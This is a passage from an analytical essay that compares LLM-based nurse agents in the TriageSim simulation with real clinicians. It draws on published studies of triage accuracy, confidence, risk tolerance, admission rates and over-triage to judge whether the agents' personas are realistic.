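To test for this, a researcher could give one borderline patient to 30 cautious human nurses and to 30 nurse agents with low risk tolerance. Suppose 18 of the humans choose level 2 and 12 choose level 3, while all 30 agents choose level 2. The agents match the humans' most common answer but show none of their disagreement, even though two of the human nurses picked at random would disagree about half the time. Testing a triage tool with these agents would therefore miss the cautious nurses who leave this patient at level 3.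 To compare guideline adherence in the same way, the researcher would look at which steps each nurse skips, since two nurses can skip the same number of steps but different ones.

In *The Average Patient*, telling the models that people differ, or adding a biography, restored little of the missing variation. Giving each simulated patient the symptoms of a real person worked better, recovering half to two-thirds of the variation in interviews. The equivalent for a nurse agent would be a record of how one real nurse handled earlier patients, including the steps she usually skipped, in place of a label such as "moderate adherence". Adding random noise until the simulated patients varied as much as real people produced unrealistic combinations of symptoms. Similarly, a nurse agent made more random would skip a different step with each patient, whereas a real nurse may habitually skip the same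 one.

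## How real nurses and doctors differ by experience, risk attitude and adherence

If novice and veteran nurses make similar triage decisions in real hospitals, a simulation whose novice and expert personas also make similar decisions may be realistic. A weak persona effect is a failure only if real clinicians differ more than the personas do.

### Experience, accuracy and confidence

In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) gave 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals 30 teaching cases from the 2005 ESI handbook. Some of TriageSim's cases come from the same handbook. The nurses chose the correct triage level 59.6% of the time. Those with up to five years in emergency nursing scored 60.5%, and those with more scored 59.3%.

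Time spent doing triage may matter more. Accuracy rose from 58.1% among nurses with up to a year of triage experience to 67.2% among those with more than three years. The researchers report no significant difference (p = 0.13), but their test ignores the order of the four experience groups. A trend test on the published counts gives p ≈ 0.03. That p-value is probably too low, because the test treats each nurse's 30 answers as independent, and the most experienced group had only six nurses. All six must have worked at the same hospital, since nobody at the other three had used the ESI for more than 30 months. That hospital discussed triage cases with its staff four times a year, so this training could explain their higher accuracy as well as experience does.

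Other studies have mixed results. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* found no association between ambulance nurses' years of experience and the triage level they assigned. *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, from Brazil, found that more experienced nurses triaged more reliably. In *Effects of Critical Thinking Disposition, Clinical Judgement, and Nurse–Physician Collaboration*, nurses with at least six years in an emergency department scored higher on a triage competency rating scale, though the scores may partly reflect confidence if the nurses rated themselves.

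Confidence seems to grow with experience. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* (Yang, Thompson and Bland, 2012) compared 63 nursing students with 34 nurses who had worked for 12 years on average. In a mock hospital room, a patient simulator and a monitor displayed the vital signs and level of consciousness of 25 patients. Participants judged whether each patient was at risk of a critical event, such as death or admission to intensive care.

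| | Students | Experienced nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 72.7% | 80.1% |
| Correct judgements | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Confidence minus accuracy (points) | −1.1 | +6.6 |

The experienced nurses' confidence was also no better a guide to which of their answers were right. The sample was large enough to make an accuracy advantage of more than 3 or 4 points unlikely. But the task gave nurses little chance to use their experience. Applying a standard warning score to the vital signs would have given the right answer for 17 of the 25 patients, or 68%, and the patients came with no story from which an experienced nurse could learn more.

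TriageSim's expert nurses, who stated more confidence than its novices, may therefore resemble real ones even if they were no more accurate. But the human gap in confidence was 7 points, so an expert persona that added 30 would greatly exaggerate it.

### One expert and 14,691 student runs

Experience might change how a clinician reaches a decision more than it changes the decision. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), a Wharton School study, recorded some of that process. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro treated each of four virtual patients 60 times in BodyInteract, a commercial training simulator. The researchers compared it with 14,691 runs by medical students and one run per case by a single emergency physician.

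In the three emergency room cases, the agent stabilised the patient in 95% of runs, compared with 89% for the students. The agent and the students chose the right diagnosis about equally often (83% and 84%). The agent carried out 22% of the recommended steps for talking to the patient, while the students carried out 62%.

The expert was not consistently faster or more successful than the students. The expert took 725 seconds on the pneumonia case, compared with an average of 620 for students, and ran out of time on the heart failure case after struggling with the simulator's menus. The expert's tests cost less than the agent's, averaging $346 compared with $660 in the two emergency room cases that the expert finished. In a simpler case, a patient with low blood sugar at home, the expert needed 6 steps and the agent about 13.

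Meincke and colleagues suggest that the expert could treat confidently on less information. But the expert may also have known what was wrong with each patient, having reviewed all the cases beforehand to check that they were realistic. Another possible explanation is thrift. Sax and colleagues cite research showing that real emergency physicians differ about twofold in how many resources they use, so one who spends half as much as the agent may just be thriftier than most. The study can't show how testing changes between student and expert, because the researchers had no record of the students' individual actions.

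The same simulator would be good for testing an experience persona. A researcher could have the agent play a student and then a veteran, and compare the tests ordered, their cost and the questions asked. Each persona would need many runs, because even with the same persona, two runs of the same emergency case shared on average only 69% to 76% of their actions.

### Risk-taking and hospital admission

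Real doctors' attitudes to risk can have a large effect on whether they admit patients. At one university teaching hospital in 1990 and 1991, emergency doctors answered six questions about how much they liked taking risks. Doctors with low risk-taking scores admitted 53% of their patients with chest pain, those with medium scores 44%, and those with high scores 31%. After adjustment for clinical factors, low scorers' patients still had nearly twice the odds of admission that medium scorers' patients had, and high scorers' patients had about half the odds.

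Later studies mostly found smaller effects. In *The effect of physician risk tolerance*, Pines, Isserman and colleagues (2010) studied 31 physicians and 2,872 patients with chest pain. The most risk-averse quarter of physicians admitted 78% of their patients, compared with 68% for the least risk-averse quarter. Each quarter had only about eight physicians, so a few unusual physicians could have produced much of that gap.

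The effect nearly disappeared in a much larger sample. Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, linked 392,676 visits in Massachusetts to a survey of the 691 clinicians who handled them. The difference between a clinician's admission rate and the rate expected for their patients had a correlation of −0.09 with the clinician's risk-taking score. The published quartiles suggest that admission rates had a standard deviation of roughly 9 percentage points. If so, clinicians one standard deviation above average in risk-taking would have an admission rate less than 2 percentage points lower than clinicians one standard deviation below. Scales for stress from uncertainty, fear of malpractice and need for certainty showed no significant association with admission rates.

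The result was clearer for older patients. Smulowitz, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department for Medicare Patients*, used the same four kinds of scale with 889 clinicians and covered 421,301 visits by patients with an average age of 73. Clinicians with lower risk tolerance consistently admitted more of these patients, especially for conditions that often lead to admission.

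A British study by Budworth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), *Is emergency doctors' tolerance of clinical uncertainty on a novel measure*, matched 39 doctors with 384 patients and found no significant link between tolerance of uncertainty and tests or costs. The best estimate was that costs fell by 7% for each point on a five-point tolerance scale, but the study was too small to rule out a fall of about 30% or a rise of almost 20%.

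Differences between the patients may partly explain why the figure was 22 points at the teaching hospital and less than 2 across Massachusetts. Whether to admit a patient with chest pain is often unclear, so a doctor's attitude to risk can affect the decision, whereas a sample of all medical conditions includes many patients for whom almost all doctors would make the same choice. Small studies also tend to produce more extreme results. Researchers testing a risk-tolerance persona should therefore report borderline patients separately and expect only a small effect among the rest.

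These studies are all about admission or testing decisions, mostly by doctors. Temperament has less influence on decisions made under a triage protocol, so the slight shift in over-triage that Srirag and colleagues found between risk-tolerance settings isn't clearly too small to be realistic.

Real clinicians' caution also varies by condition. In the 2024 study, Smulowitz and colleagues checked whether clinicians who admitted unusually many patients with one condition did the same with another. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, consistency was 0.48 between heart problems and fainting, but only 0.17 between heart problems and pneumonia. A nurse persona that made an agent equally cautious about every complaint would be more consistent than these clinicians.

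Experienced clinicians are not consistently bolder than junior ones. Massachusetts emergency clinicians over 50 reported less fear of malpractice than those aged 35 or under, by about 3 points on a scale from 6 to 36. But Budworth and colleagues found no notable link between seniority and tolerance of uncertainty. In *Physician Variability in Management of Emergency Department Patients with Chest Pain*, doctors who had left medical school longer ago tended, if anything, to admit more patients. A simulation whose experts are mostly bold may therefore not match real staff.

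### Following the protocol

The Swiss nurses could consult a printed copy of the ESI algorithm, yet 40% of their answers differed from the handbook's. Their agreement with one another was fairly high (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so they must often have made the same mistakes. For example, only one of the 69 gave the right triage level to a patient with chronic lung disease, breathlessness and fever. The nurses would have agreed less if each had broken the rules in their own way, so their errors don't show that they ignored the protocol.

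Differences between hospitals were sometimes much larger than those between more and less experienced nurses. For level 1 cases, nurses at one hospital were right 14% of the time and those at another 54%. Jordi and colleagues point out that the two hospitals with the best results on these cases ran regular refresher training. A persona that includes how the nurse's hospital trains staff and interprets the protocol might therefore be more realistic than one defined only by "moderate adherence".

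It is less clear whether real nurses who follow protocol strictly check more vital signs, as the simulated ones did in TriageSim. In *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors*, a survey of 300 nurses in Saudi Arabia, 93.3% agreed that triage starts with taking the vital signs, but nurses may not do this in practice. To find out, an observer would need to record both the protocol steps each nurse followed and the vital signs they measured.

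Caution can also lead to extra checks. In the study by Pines and colleagues, the most risk-averse physicians ordered blood tests for heart damage in 83% of patients, compared with 78% for the least risk-averse. The number of checks a nurse agent makes may therefore reflect its risk tolerance as well as its guideline adherence.

### Real over-triage beside the simulated 0.40

Real over-triage rates depend heavily on which patients a study counts as truly urgent. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* covers 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, and treats urgent triage as correct only if the patient went on to a critical care unit. Only 30.4% of patients did, so up to 69.6% could count as over-triaged. With the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), 65.5% were over-triaged.

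*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) used a label closer to what a triage nurse can know. Senior nurses in Hong Kong read 236 real cases and agreed on a triage level for each, using only the information available at triage. The researchers then tested the language model DeepSeek-V3 on the same cases.

| Who assigned the level | Reference label | Over-triage | Under-triage |
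|---|---|---|---|
| Californian nurses (Sax and colleagues) | Care the patient later received | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Swiss nurses (Jordi and colleagues) | Handbook's answer | 13.6% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Wong and Wong) | Senior nurses' consensus, in three bands | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| TriageSim nurses with low risk tolerance (Srirag and colleagues) | Mostly the level a hospital nurse recorded | 40% | Not reported |

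The Californian over-triage rate of 28.9% is a poor benchmark for TriageSim, because the two rates cover different mistakes. By the Californian definition, a level 2 patient was over-triaged only if they used fewer than two kinds of resource. A nurse could therefore have assigned level 2 to every level 3 patient who needed two or more kinds of resource without raising the over-triage rate. In TriageSim, each of those decisions would be an error, and low risk tolerance should affect them most. There is also no single human rate to match, because rates varied 2.5-fold among the 21 Californian hospitals.

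The 40% over-triage rate of TriageSim's agents comes on top of any over-triage by the hospital's nurses, because about 80% of the labels are levels that a real nurse chose. If the nurse assigned level 3 to a patient who needed only one test, a nurse agent that did the same would count as correct.

Case mix doesn't explain the gap between the agents and the Swiss nurses. TriageSim has many more patients at the extremes than the Californian hospitals did (9% at level 1 and 11% at level 5, compared with less than 1% at each), but the handbook cases are also spread widely across the levels. The Swiss nurses erred mostly by giving patients too little urgency. If they had triaged TriageSim's mix of patients with the same error rates at each level, they would have over-triaged about 13% and under-triaged about 26%.

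The Hong Kong result suggests that much of the agents' caution comes from the underlying models. The 28.8% over-triage rate counts only errors that moved a patient between three bands: levels 1 and 2, level 3, and levels 4 and 5. Across all five levels, the model was wrong on 45.8% of cases, so its over-triage rate must have been between about 29% and 44%, which includes TriageSim's 40%. When Wong and Wong also gave the model relevant guideline sections and similar past cases, over-triage across the three bands fell to 12.7% and under-triage barely changed. Real examples from a hospital may therefore change a nurse agent's caution more than a label such as "high risk tolerance".

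The Californian nurses had an overall under-triage rate of only 3.3%, but they gave level 1 or 2 to just 65.9% of the patients who later needed a critical intervention. A simulated nurse could match the overall rate and still be much better or worse than real nurses at recognising the sickest patients, so a comparison should report results for those patients separately.

The most direct comparison would be to give TriageSim's nurse agents the 30 cases that the Swiss nurses triaged, so that both groups had the same patients, protocol and reference labels. If agents with high risk tolerance still over-triaged far more than 13.6% of the cases, even the most risk-tolerant setting would be more cautious than a typical nurse in that study.
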